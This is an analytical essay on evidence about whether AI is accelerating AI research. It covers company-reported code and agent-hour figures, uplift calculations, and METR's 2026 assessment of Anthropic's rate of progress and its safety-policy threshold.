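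The speedrun partly supports him. Bundling several known techniques made training 32 per cent faster, and importing existing software made it 30 per cent faster, both larger gains than Muon's. People made these changes, but the changes required knowledge of other people's work more than invention, and models have plenty of that knowledge.

Even the transformer may have been less of a leap than it seems. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) reports the AI researcher Sholto Douglas's argument that someone could have invented it two years earlier. Patel explains that many researchers had already seen the value of attention, the mechanism at its core.

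That is easier to see in hindsight. Thirty known techniques can form 4,060 groups of three, and a researcher in 2015 could not look up which one mattered. Choosing which techniques to combine therefore takes taste too, unless testing is cheap enough to try every combination. At $100 per test, roughly the cost of the chip time in one TasteVal run, testing all 4,060 would cost about $400,000, which a frontier company could easily afford. At $1 million per test, it would cost about $4 billion.

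Small gains could also add up. The changes that Karpathy's autoresearch kept were worth about 0.6 per cent each. About 180 of them would triple efficiency, which is a year's progress by the estimate that Cunningham and colleagues use. At autoresearch's success rate, finding them would take roughly 6,400 attempts. But GPT-5.5 needed 650 attempts to gain half a per cent on the heavily optimised speedrun. At that rate, tripling efficiency would take more than 140,000 attempts. So whether shallow gains are enough depends mostly on how quickly they become harder to find, and on how many still work in larger models.

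### What mathematical proofs say about experiments

In the autumn of 2026, AI solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven questions that each carry a million-dollar prize, in 88 hours. Patel also points to hundreds of results that leading mathematicians and computer scientists had sought for decades. Some of that autumn's proofs used new constructions, so models can now do more than rearrange published ideas.

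In an essay that Patel quotes, Ord says of AI models that there is "very little evidence that they can ask powerful questions" or open new fields of mathematics. Patel replies that AI research needs this less than mathematics does. Mathematicians value a proof largely for what it helps them understand, while an AI company mainly wants to know whether a method works, so solving a long list of narrow problems would be worth more to the company than to mathematicians. This is a good reply to the claim that progress must wait for models that can found new fields.

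It is less convincing about experiments. A model can check a proof at every step without training anything, so a thousand failed attempts take only the model's own reasoning. A thousand failed training experiments at $1 million each would cost $1 billion. Experimental results are also noisy, and unlike a correct proof, an improvement found in a small model may not hold in a large one.

The shadow evaluations suggest that this difference matters. There too, people supplied the question and the agents started with reasonable ideas, but the agents had no clear sign of whether they were getting closer to an answer. The comparison is imperfect because different, mostly newer models produced the proofs. A better test would give those models the question from an unpublished AI paper and have its authors grade the result.

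Cindy Wu, one of Patel's critics, argues that defining a good measure of progress is most of the work of building general AI. Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, answers that AI research already has many measures, such as a model's error on unseen text or how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game. He also suggests testing whether an AI trained only on writing from before 1700 could work out general relativity. Error on unseen text is easy to measure but is the kind of target Lambert distrusts. The relativity test would be much harder to pass by accident, but scoring each new method would require a separate training run.

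## Reading what AI companies report about their own speed-up

Outside tests can't show how much a model helps the people building its successor, because those people have private code, far more chips, and colleagues who notice when the model makes mistakes. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI published figures on their own research. Most of these figures measure activity, such as lines of code or hours of agent use. To draw a conclusion about AI progress from them, readers have to estimate how much more productive that activity makes researchers, and then how much the added productivity speeds up progress.

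### Code, agent hours and experiments

The best-known numbers come from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June. By May, Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of the code that Anthropic merged into its shared codebase. Before Claude Code came out in February 2025, the share was in the low single digits. In the second quarter of 2026, the average contributor merged eight times as much code per day as in the years before 2025.

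We can learn very little about speed from the 80 per cent figure because, as Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* points out, nobody knows how to convert a share of code into a speed-up for engineers. Suppose an engineer codes for four hours of an eight-hour day, and Claude takes over 80 per cent of the lines. The engineer gets through about 14 per cent more work if those lines were easy and used to take one hour, but 67 per cent more if they used to take 3.2 hours.

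The eightfold figure is more useful because it measures how much people produce, but Anthropic says it almost certainly overstates the true gain in productivity.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, counts the time agents spend working. In mid-August, agents in the research organisation ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. Before June, they had run for less time than people worked. The median researcher used more than $600 of computing a day at customer prices, and the heaviest tenth of users more than $7,000. But an hour of agent time is not equivalent to an hour of a researcher's time. If three copies of an agent look for the same bug and one finds it, the hours of all three count towards the total.

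OpenAI also reports that the number of experiments per person running them reached a record in August. Its compute had also grown significantly, which could have raised the number even if the agents didn't help. OpenAI expects overall progress to speed up by less than the increase in these figures.

Earlier, in December 2025, OpenAI staff said that engineers using its coding agent, Codex, finished about 70 per cent more code changes. More than 92 per cent of technical staff already used Codex, so if the figure compares users with non-users, the non-users were a small and probably unusual minority.

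### Who still chooses what to try

Both companies report that people still provide most of the judgement. According to Anthropic, Claude can match or beat skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment, but people are much better at choosing goals, deciding which results to trust and recognising dead ends. OpenAI describes its system as a "research intern" that can do well-defined tasks lasting up to a few days under human direction. People still stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

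OpenAI also sorted its agents' output by type of work and found that high-level planning made up a minimal fraction of it. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because decisions take few words. An agent might write 50,000 words of code to test an idea and 20 words recommending that the team drop it.

Anthropic's strongest results come from tasks with a score. When it asks each new model to make a small training program run faster, the average speed-up rose from about 3x for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 to about 52x for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a 4x speed-up. Anthropic warns that these multiples depend on how inefficient the original program was and don't apply to real training runs.

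One of its tests comes closer to measuring research taste. Anthropic took 129 moments from real research sessions when the researcher was about to take a detour, showed models the work up to that point, and asked them for a next step. Another Claude model, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the tested model or the researcher had the better idea. It rated Claude Opus 4.5's idea better 51 per cent of the time and Mythos Preview's 64 per cent of the time.

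The rise is informative, but 64 per cent does not mean that Mythos Preview has better judgement than the researchers, because Anthropic chose moments when the researchers had gone wrong. On 127 other moments, when the researcher's step had been good, the models won only about 20 per cent of the time. At these rates, a model would win more than half the time overall only if the researcher went wrong on more than two thirds of steps.

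Anthropic argues that its evidence implies "compounding acceleration" even if Claude never acquires good research taste, because setting the direction is only a single-digit percentage of the work. But if people keep doing 5 per cent of the work at their old speed, research can become at most 20 times faster, however fast Claude does the rest. That would still be an enormous gain. Anthropic has already run into a smaller version of this limit, since people can't review code as fast as Claude writes it.

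In September, Anthropic published its method for measuring how much of its AI R&D is done by AI. *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) describes the worry as a shift from a stage where "AI collaborates" with people to one where "AI leads" by making decisions such as which direction research should take.

### From eight times the code to researcher uplift

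In July 2026, Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, worked out what eight times as much code would imply for researcher uplift. Suppose researchers used to spend half their time on code and half on everything else, such as planning and interpreting results, and AI speeds up only the code. The Cobb-Douglas formula then gives

uplift = (increase in code)^(share of time once spent coding) = 8^0.5 = 2.83.

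This assumes that a line of new code is as useful as a line of old code, and that researchers divide their time in the way that gets the most research done. It also assumes a particular degree of substitution between coding and other work. Kwa tried other degrees, and the answer hardly changed:

| Elasticity of substitution between code and other work | Implied speed-up per hour of coding | Share of time now spent coding | Uplift |
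|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23.3 times | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | 8.0 times | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.91 |

If coding is a poor substitute for other work, researchers spend less time on it once it becomes faster, and more time on whatever is now holding them up. In that case, AI must have made each hour of coding about 23 times as productive for total code to have grown eightfold. If coding is a good substitute, researchers spend most of the day on it, and a much smaller speed-up per hour produces the same amount of code. If coding and other work have to be done in fixed proportions, code could at most have doubled, because even if coding took no time, researchers would gain only the half of the day they used to spend on it.

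The stability is partly luck, because the effects cancel almost exactly when code has grown about 7.4-fold, which is close to Anthropic's figure.

The estimate is much less stable when the other assumptions change. Kwa puts the old share of time spent coding at one half because most people he asked found that reasonable, and says that a more thorough analysis should vary it. The new code may also be worth less than the old. In METR's 2025 trial with software developers, they wrote about 1.83 times as many lines for a task when they could use AI, with an interval from 1.22 to 2.57. At that rate, eight times the code is only 4.4 times as much in human terms. Kwa's colleague Nate Rush suggests that the real increase could be nearer 2.5 times, if AI code is 1.5 times as wordy and roughly half of it has very little value. The same formula then gives:

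| Real increase in useful code | Coding once took 30% of the time | 50% | 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 times | 1.9 | 2.8 | 4.3 |
| 4.4 times | 1.6 | 2.1 | 2.8 |
| 2.5 times | 1.3 | 1.6 | 1.9 |

Kwa argues convincingly that wordiness can't explain most of the later growth in code per person. Code per person was 2.5 times the old level in late 2025, 5.8 times in early 2026 and 8 times in the second quarter. Claude was probably already writing most of the code at the start of that period, and newer models don't seem much wordier.

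The reply does not deal with code of little value, which people write more of as coding gets easier. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors at Anthropic by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that the job would have taken a person four years. But Anthropic says the work would not otherwise have been done, so nobody thought it was worth four years of an engineer's time. Counting it as four years of output would greatly exaggerate the gain.

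The eightfold figure also covers contributors outside research. If much of the new code is for products, it may bring in customers without speeding up research. But Kwa's calculation leaves out any help with work other than coding. If AI made that work 1.3 times as fast, uplift would rise from 2.83 to 3.22.

Kwa also tried a version in which AI speeds up important code less than unimportant code, and got 2.33 to 2.66. Overall, he estimates that the uplift is about 2.5 and probably above 2. That is a reasonable guess, but the code figures alone aren't enough to rule out 1.5.

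### Why people misjudge their own speed

Anthropic's researchers gave a higher estimate. In March 2026, Anthropic asked 130 employees from its research teams to compare their output with Mythos Preview to what they would produce without any AI, and the median answer was about four times as much. The question covered only projects they would have worked on anyway, so it should have excluded jobs like the 800 fixes. Anthropic still expects that the true increase in output was somewhat lower.

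METR (2026) describes two trials that give reason to be cautious about self-reported speed-ups. In the first, which ran from February to June 2025, experienced open-source developers listed tasks they planned to do, and METR randomly chose which ones they could use AI for. Tasks took 19 per cent longer with AI (interval 2 to 39 per cent), but the developers believed that AI had made them about 20 per cent faster.

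The developers could not see how long the same task would have taken without AI, and neither can Anthropic's employees. If Anthropic's staff overestimated their speed by the same factor as the developers, an uplift of 4 would really be 2.8. That is almost exactly Kwa's first result, but the agreement is weak evidence because part of the developers' error came from inexperience with AI tools, and nobody knows whether the error grows or shrinks as the tools improve.

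METR began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. Across more than 800 tasks, the original developers took 18 per cent less time with AI (interval from 38 per cent less to 9 per cent more), and the new developers took 4 per cent less (from 15 per cent less to 9 per cent more). Both intervals include zero, so AI may have had no effect on the time either group took.

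METR considers these numbers unreliable because so many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30 to 50 per cent of participants withheld tasks they didn't want to risk having to do without AI. One participant didn't finish any of the tasks that had to be done without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which made it easier to decline.

In a hypothetical case, a developer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours without AI. AI would cut four of them to two hours each and the other six to nine hours each, saving 38 per cent of the total time. If the developer leaves the four tasks where AI helps most out of the trial, the trial will show a saving of only 10 per cent.

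The true speed-up in late 2025 was therefore probably larger than METR measured. The 19 per cent slowdown is also poor evidence about the agents of late 2026, which are far more capable. But the first trial still shows that experienced people can be wrong about whether AI helps them at all, and surveying more of them doesn't correct for that.

### From uplift to the pace of progress

Even a reliable figure for uplift would still need the second conversion, from uplift to the pace of progress. Kwa uses a formula from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, which gives labour a weight of 0.55 and compute a weight of 0.45, as Tadepalli does. With these weights, an uplift of 2.83 makes progress 2.83^0.55 = 1.77 times as fast, and doubling the pace takes an uplift of about 3.5.

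Other estimates of the uplift needed are higher. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* puts it at around 5. It also quotes Anthropic's own view that a doubling would require roughly ten times the uplift the company observed, which would be about 40 if the observed figure is the fourfold one. If the pace of progress is a fixed power of uplift, the same uplift of 2.83 has quite different effects:

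| Estimate | Uplift needed to double the pace | Pace with an uplift of 2.83 |
|---|---|---|
| Kwa | 3.5 | 1.8 times |
| Redwood Research | 5 | 1.6 times |
| Anthropic | 40 | 1.2 times |

Redwood Research is very sceptical of Anthropic's figure, and with good reason. The figure would give labour a weight of less than a fifth, which is hard to reconcile with how much companies pay their researchers.

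OpenAI has some indirect evidence that a shortage of chips was holding research back. In August, it restricted work on its Astra models for security reasons. Over the following week, the chips allocated to training experiments on Astra-class models fell by 59 per cent, but experiments on other models took up about 85 per cent of the freed capacity. Researchers evidently had other uses for the chips, as we would expect if experiments had been waiting for compute. But some of the replacement experiments may have been much less valuable than the ones they replaced.

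"Twice as fast" is also ambiguous. A company might be comparing its progress with what it would achieve today without AI, or with its own progress a few years ago. The second comparison also includes the effect of having more chips. In Kwa's example, compute grows eightfold over two years while uplift reaches 3.5. Progress would be about five times as fast as before, although AI assistance accounted for only a doubling.

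### METR's reviews of two risk reports

Both of the 2026 Anthropic risk reports discussed here depended partly on such estimates. In February, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker model, causing a catastrophe by automating R&D. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* accepts that conclusion but finds the evidence for it inadequate.

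Much of the criticism concerned a survey of how employees used the model. METR thought the sample too small, the answer options too coarse and the framing poor, and cited its own research on how badly calibrated such answers are. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no", which would shift the result by 5 percentage points in a survey of 20 people, for example. More importantly, Anthropic's argument overlooked that AI could speed up R&D substantially before automating it fully.

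METR agreed with the report's conclusion, but would probably have disagreed based on the report's evidence alone. It agreed because of what had become known since the model's release, including the results of METR's own tests and the lack of any public report that the model had automated an important field.

In its August report, Anthropic told the public that AI had made its research significantly faster, though not twice as fast (Benzinga, *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns*, 2026). *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) quotes the public wording as "not yet by a factor of 2" and reports that a private version, which METR read, added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". Using figures from the private version, METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97.

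The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far too small to measure, since an error of 10 per cent would put the true value anywhere from about 1.8 to 2.2. The gap matters because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold at exactly 2. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains that a company reaches this threshold if it observes or expects progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. In early November, Anthropic stated in the filing for its public offering that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra concluded from METR's findings that Anthropic had probably already met it.

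Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2, and it thought that estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, so "Not yet by a factor of 2" may have been true. But a reader of the public version would have thought the question settled, even though Anthropic considered a factor of 2 or more plausible. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the mid-July models was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

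### Figures that would settle more

Companies could narrow these ranges considerably with data they have or could easily collect. For example, they could report how researchers divided their time before AI agents and how they divide it now. If coding used to take 30 per cent of the time rather than 50, Kwa's figure of 2.83 falls to 1.9. The current division would also show how well coding substitutes for other work and how much time people spend checking what agents produce.

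Another is how the research budget divides between staff and compute, with compute for running agents counted separately from compute for experiments. This would help determine the weight of labour in the second conversion. It could also show whether AI is replacing people, because spending would then move from salaries to agents. A single total for compute can't show that, since it also rises when a company runs larger experiments.

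A company could find out how much of its new code is useful by taking samples of human and AI code, removing every line that makes no difference to what the program does, and comparing what is left. It could then check how much of the code still runs six months later. For research, it could list the changes that went into each new model, with how much compute each change saved and whether a person or an agent proposed it. If agents wrote 90 per cent of the code but proposed only 5 per cent of the savings, their high share of the code would be much less impressive.

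Companies are also in a much better position than METR to run a proper trial, because they can assign tools to employees instead of asking for volunteers. A company could give half its research teams, chosen at random, a new model a month before the rest, then compare how many useful findings each group gets from the same amount of compute. Since both groups would already have an older model, the trial would measure what the new one adds, not the total effect of AI, but the argument about feedback depends mostly on what each new model adds. The drawback would be a month's delay for half the teams. The trial might still understate the effect, because findings can take longer than a month to prove useful and teams share results.

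Some companies have started to publish measures of results as well as activity. In December, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) reported the trend in Anthropic's pretraining loss, the error its models make in predicting text after the first stage of training. OpenAI had published its own trend the month before. Nobody can improve this measure just by writing more code, but it leaves out everything models learn in later training, and it can't separate the effect of AI assistance from that of more chips.

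Outsiders would still have to trust the numbers. Anthropic plans to host independent evaluators from several organisations to monitor figures like these, with access comparable to that of its own risk assessors. But giving evaluators access doesn't ensure that the public sees the evidence. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, because it could help other developers move faster. That is a serious reason to keep a training method secret, but it hardly applies to how researchers spend their time or how a budget is split between salaries and chips.

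## Judging whether AI progress as a whole has sped up, and why

Code counts and staff surveys describe the work that goes into research. Finding out whether AI progress itself has sped up requires comparing the resulting models with earlier ones. Even a clear speed-up would not show that AI caused it, because a company can also get faster by buying more chips or having one very good idea.

METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026, is the most thorough attempt to answer both questions. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, and guessed that AI was responsible for most of the speed-up. The public can partly check the speed-up against benchmark scores, but the guess about its cause depends mainly on evidence that Anthropic redacted.

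### Eleven weeks with Anthropic's records

METR's staff worked with Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the team at about two and a half full-time people. The team interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of Anthropic's models, mostly to analyse the data.

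Some of the scores came from unreleased Anthropic models. As Brinsa explains, METR did not ask to try these models itself, so it relied on Anthropic's own test results. It dated each model by the day most employees could use it.

METR compared how fast Anthropic's scores rose before and after October 2025 on AECI, the company's internal version of the ECI. Its main estimate is that scores rose 1.9 times as fast afterwards, which amounts to about two years of progress at the old rate in one year.

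| Basis of the estimate | Pace compared with before |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, main analysis | 1.9 times (95 per cent interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Anthropic's models, other ways of analysing the benchmarks | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | about 2 times, with 1.3 or 3 no surprise |

The low end of the second row matters most, because at 1.1 times there would be hardly any speed-up to explain. Most, but not all, of the METR staff who worked on the assessment shared the overall judgement.

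METR offers two explanations for the drop to 1.4 when it adds other companies' models. One is that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low. If its models had been improving by 20 points a year rather than 15, a recent pace of 28 would be a speed-up of only 1.4. The other is that rival companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks than Anthropic does, which would make their scores less reliable and 1.9 the more accurate estimate.

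The public index gives some reason to prefer the lower figure for the industry as a whole. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra scored 166 by the autumn of 2026, a rise of about 14 points a year, which is close to the earlier trend. This doesn't contradict METR's estimate, because the public index uses different benchmarks and leaves out unreleased models. But a company can also speed up by catching up with its rivals, and METR lists an unusually slow past rate at Anthropic as a reason its estimate could be too high.

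### What a point on the index is worth

A change of units can't create an acceleration. If Anthropic multiplied every AECI score by ten, both growth rates would be ten times as large and their ratio would still be 1.9. But an uneven scale could make progress appear to accelerate, if a point at the top represents a smaller improvement than a point lower down. The rate of progress in points could then double while the rate of progress in anything a company cares about stayed the same.

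Old benchmarks make this more likely. In the formula behind the public index, improving from 97 to 99 per cent on a benchmark raises a model's estimated capability 14 times as much as improving from 50 to 52 per cent. When a model scores near the top, a few questions with wrong official answers can therefore greatly change that estimate. METR warns that Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated, meaning that the best models already get nearly everything right. Using many benchmarks reduces the problem, but only if enough of them are still hard.

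A gain could be measured in a more natural unit, such as the extra training compute that would have been needed to produce it with the old methods. On the public index, each doubling of compute has added about 4.5 points, so a 28-point gain would equal about six doublings. This conversion is reliable only if that rate still holds for models far beyond those used to estimate it.

AECI is also limited to work that a program or another model can grade, and companies can train models directly on such work. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) notes METR's caution that the results may not reflect progress on less clearly defined work, and that models overfitted to the benchmarks could have raised the estimate. Agents did badly in the shadow evaluations, so the pace of progress could have doubled on AECI but changed much less in open-ended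 research.

### The jump that AI did not cause

Anthropic had already reported one apparent acceleration in the spring. Claude Mythos Preview, announced on 7 April 2026, two months after Claude Opus 4.6, scored far above the trend. In the model's system card, the document describing its tests, Anthropic estimated the acceleration for two possible starting points. If the trend changed with Claude Opus 4.5, growth rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a factor of 1.9. If it changed with Opus 4.6, growth rose from 15.7 to 67.4 points a year, a factor of 4.3.

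The second figure is so large because it expresses one jump as an annual rate. Suppose a company normally gains 15 points a year and then finds a training method that adds 10 points once. Its models improve by 25 points that year, 1.7 times the usual amount, and by 15 again the next year. Measuring only the two months around the discovery would show a much larger speedup. Claude Opus 4.7, announced nine days after Mythos Preview, was back on the old trend, but it belonged to a different line of models, so its result doesn't prove that the jump was temporary.

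Anthropic was confident that the gains it could identify came from human research. The people responsible told it in interviews that the older, less capable models available at the time had not helped significantly. By the company's own account, then, the fastest release up to that point was not an example of AI improving AI. This account is hard to check because Anthropic kept the details of the advance secret and showed more only to outside reviewers. The interviews also relied on people's sense of how much AI had helped them, which proved unreliable in METR's trial with software developers.

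Only later models could show whether the faster pace would last. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) says the public models alone still fit a one-time jump at Mythos Preview followed by progress at the old rate, but argues that the unreleased models rule this out. Anthropic had published an estimate of roughly 1.7 with one of its Haiku models, and adding the latest of the unreleased models raised it to 1.9. The case for a lasting speed-up therefore depends heavily on models that nobody outside Anthropic has tested.

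### Why training compute is the easiest cause to exclude

Training compute was already growing before October 2025, so it can explain a speed-up only if it began to grow faster. METR reviewed Anthropic's figures and confidently ruled this out.

If faster growth in training compute had doubled the rate of progress, it would be hard to miss. On the public index, fourfold growth in training compute adds about 9 of the 14 points gained each year. To raise the total to 28 with no other change, compute would have to add 23 points, which would take just over five doublings. Anthropic would have needed to increase the compute in its training runs about 35-fold in a year instead of fourfold.

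The role of AI is much harder to establish, because there is no record of what the same researchers would have achieved without it. METR had no decisive evidence, and Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share. METR guesses, with substantial uncertainty, that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the current speed-up, but this estimate does not cover the whole year. METR thinks other factors probably contributed in late 2025, which fits Anthropic's account of Mythos Preview. On the simplest reading of the 80 per cent figure, if progress is now twice as fast as before, it would be 1.2 times as fast without AI.

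Tadepalli disagrees with METR about experiment compute, which is still included when training compute is excluded. Anthropic had good reason to give its faster researchers more chips, and Tadepalli calculates that counting those chips separately reduces AI's share of the acceleration to less than half. In a simplified version of the calculation, with Tadepalli's weights of 0.55 for labour and 0.45 for research compute, doubling both doubles the speed of software progress, and labour accounts for 55 per cent of the gain on a logarithmic scale. Multiplying that by METR's 80 per cent gives AI a share of 44 per cent.

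The disagreement is partly about what counts as a cause. If Anthropic ran more experiments because AI had made its researchers faster, then AI caused those experiments too, and METR's higher figure is defensible. But Tadepalli's way of counting is better for judging whether acceleration is self-sustaining, because self-sustaining acceleration has to continue when the number of chips stops growing. Public figures don't show how much of Anthropic's compute went to research. METR had also planned to check how Anthropic divided its compute between capabilities and safety work, but Anthropic dropped that part of the assessment before METR had reached a conclusion.

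### From a doubled pace to a tenfold uplift

Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, argues in three steps that if AI has doubled the overall pace of progress, Anthropic's researchers must have become far more than twice as fast.

A model's capability depends on training compute as well as on algorithms. Suppose each used to contribute half of the progress, and progress is now twice as fast. If training compute still grows at its old rate, algorithms have to improve three times as fast as before to make up the difference. If algorithms used to contribute two thirds, they have to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra widens this range to between 2 and 3 times because of uncertainty about the size of the speed-up and about AI's share of it.

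Cotra next assumes a Cobb-Douglas formula in which labour and experiment compute have equal weight, so the pace of algorithmic improvement rises with the square root of labour. Making that pace 2 to 3 times as fast then requires a researcher uplift of 4 to 9. This assumes experiment compute has kept growing at its old rate. If Anthropic had twice as much experiment compute as the old trend implies, the required uplift would halve to between 2 and 4.5.

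Finally, faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. Suppose research effort had to double every year to maintain the old pace. To maintain twice that pace in algorithms, it would have to quadruple every year. If growth in staff and chips still supplies only one of those two doublings, AI has to supply the other each year. Under Cotra's formula, an uplift of 4 at the start would have to reach 8 after six months. Cotra therefore suggests that the uplift needed today, after several months of faster progress, may be about 10, but stresses that it could be substantially more or less.

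Cotra compares an uplift of 10 to a researcher thinking, reading and typing ten times as fast, and so living through ten days for every day that passes outside. A team of ten would usually achieve less than this, because its members have to divide the work and wait for one another. Anthropic probably could not have achieved the same speed-up however many people it hired.

The result is very sensitive to the pace it starts from. The next table uses equal shares for algorithms and training compute and equal weights for labour and experiments, attributes the whole speed-up to AI, and leaves out the last step:

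| Overall pace | Pace of algorithmic improvement | Researcher uplift needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 1.6 times | 2.6 |
| 1.4 times | 1.8 times | 3.2 |
| 2 times | 3 times | 9 |
| 3 times | 5 times | 25 |

METR would not be surprised by any pace in the table, so its assessment is compatible with an uplift anywhere from less than 3 to more than 20. An uplift of 2.5, which Kwa estimated from Anthropic's code in the second quarter, would make overall progress only about 1.3 times as fast by the same calculation. Either uplift has risen a great deal since then, or the true speed-up is near the bottom of METR's range, or extra compute for experiments caused part of the speed-up.

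Cotra notes that staff reported an uplift of about 12, which is surprisingly close to 10. METR gave those answers little weight because they came from informal polls on the company's messaging system. The agreement is no more reassuring than the one between Kwa's estimate and the earlier survey.

The required uplift depends as much on the square root as on the starting pace. If labour had a weight of one third, the required uplift would be the cube of the algorithmic speed-up, or between 8 and 27. If labour and compute were poor substitutes, there might be no uplift large enough. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, Forethought's ceiling on research progress is twice the old pace, so algorithms could never improve three times as fast unless experiment compute also grew faster. A real doubling of overall progress would therefore be evidence against the more severe compute bottlenecks.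 This makes it more unfortunate that outsiders can't see how much compute Anthropic's researchers were using.

### What outsiders have to take on trust

Anthropic redacted important intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR also did not publish separate estimates for different stages of training.

The chair of a House of Commons committee later asked about the redactions, and Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland replied on 4 December. In that reply, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, White (2026) broadly agreed with METR's conclusions but refused to give the committee the full report, and accepted that withholding it makes METR's work hard for others to verify.

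Indirect evidence suggests that the unpublished material was persuasive. Mowshowitz reports that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that Ryan Greenblatt, whose formula for research progress Kwa and Tadepalli both use, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. People are more convincing when private data changes their minds than when it confirms what they predicted. But METR says that its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain how to interpret much of the evidence, so the unpublished material may not contain clear proof.

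METR kept control of its methods and conclusions and had the right to say when a finding depended on redacted material. However, it was not fully independent. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work. METR also acknowledges that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies.

The timing gave Anthropic a financial interest in METR's result. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the filing for its public offering, is dated 26 October, three days before METR's work at the company ended, and the shares began trading two weeks after METR published. An independent finding that recursive self-improvement had begun could attract investors, but it could also alarm regulators. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's business plan depends on recursive self-improvement. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating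 AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that the chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called in September for the whole industry to slow down, and such a finding supports his call.

These interests don't all favour the same answer, and METR criticised Anthropic's August risk report for understating the acceleration, which would be unexpected in an assessment written to please the company. The more serious weakness is that the detailed evidence comes from one company. A similar assessment of OpenAI or Google DeepMind would show whether others sped up at the same time. They should have if the cause is AI that all of them can build or buy.

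### A threshold that does not require observation

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at a doubling of the pace of progress, with AI as a plausible cause. The policy measures that doubling against the fastest sustained rate, whereas METR compared recent progress with the average from March 2024 to October 2025. If the average was 15 points a year and the fastest sustained rate was 18, a pace of 28 would be 1.9 times the average but only 1.6 times the fastest rate. The policy also covers capabilities overall, while METR's conclusion covers well-specified tasks. In other respects the threshold is easier to meet, because the company doesn't have to prove that AI is the cause and can rely on a forecast.

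On 10 November, Anthropic said in an amended version of its filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models", so the announcement is weak evidence that AI had already doubled the pace. It does show that the company, which has seen everything METR saw, took a doubling seriously enough to tell prospective investors about it.

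### Better judgement or faster coding

AECI scores measure how good a finished model is, not how its developer improved it. A company that runs twice as many experiments could get the same score as one that learns twice as much from each experiment, even though only the second has better research taste.

Models' research taste probably did not cause the initial speed-up, because it was still weak when progress accelerated. METR dates the faster pace from October 2025. At that time, GPT-5 had a compute multiplier of 0.12 on TasteVal, and GPT-5.2 reached only 0.28 in December. Researchers had little reason to let such models choose their experiments. Human ideas, extra chips and faster coding are more likely causes, and Anthropic credits human ideas for Mythos Preview. Well into 2026, Claude Opus 5 became the first model to pass the expert baseline, so taste could have contributed to more recent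 progress.

An uplift as high as 10, if real, would suggest that AI is speeding up more than coding. If researchers used to spend half their time on code, Kwa's formula gives an uplift of 10 from coding alone only if useful code per person rises a hundredfold. If they used to spend 70 per cent of their time on it, the rise would have to be about 27-fold. Anthropic's figure for the second quarter was eightfold. But the work other than coding includes reading papers, monitoring training runs and writing reports, and AI can speed these up without good judgement about experiments.

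METR's findings suggest that people still supply most of the judgement in the most important parts of model training. It reports that AI can't yet make "highly significant and fully autonomous contributions" to those parts, although Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life" that such contributions could come soon. A model that can't run a project alone might still help a person choose better experiments, so this doesn't rule out a contribution from models' research taste.

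People's judgement has not stopped the acceleration so far. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent progress from speeding up further over the next year. Anthropic redacted the analysis behind this finding, so it isn't clear whether METR expects models' research taste to improve or people to keep up with a growing number of experiments.

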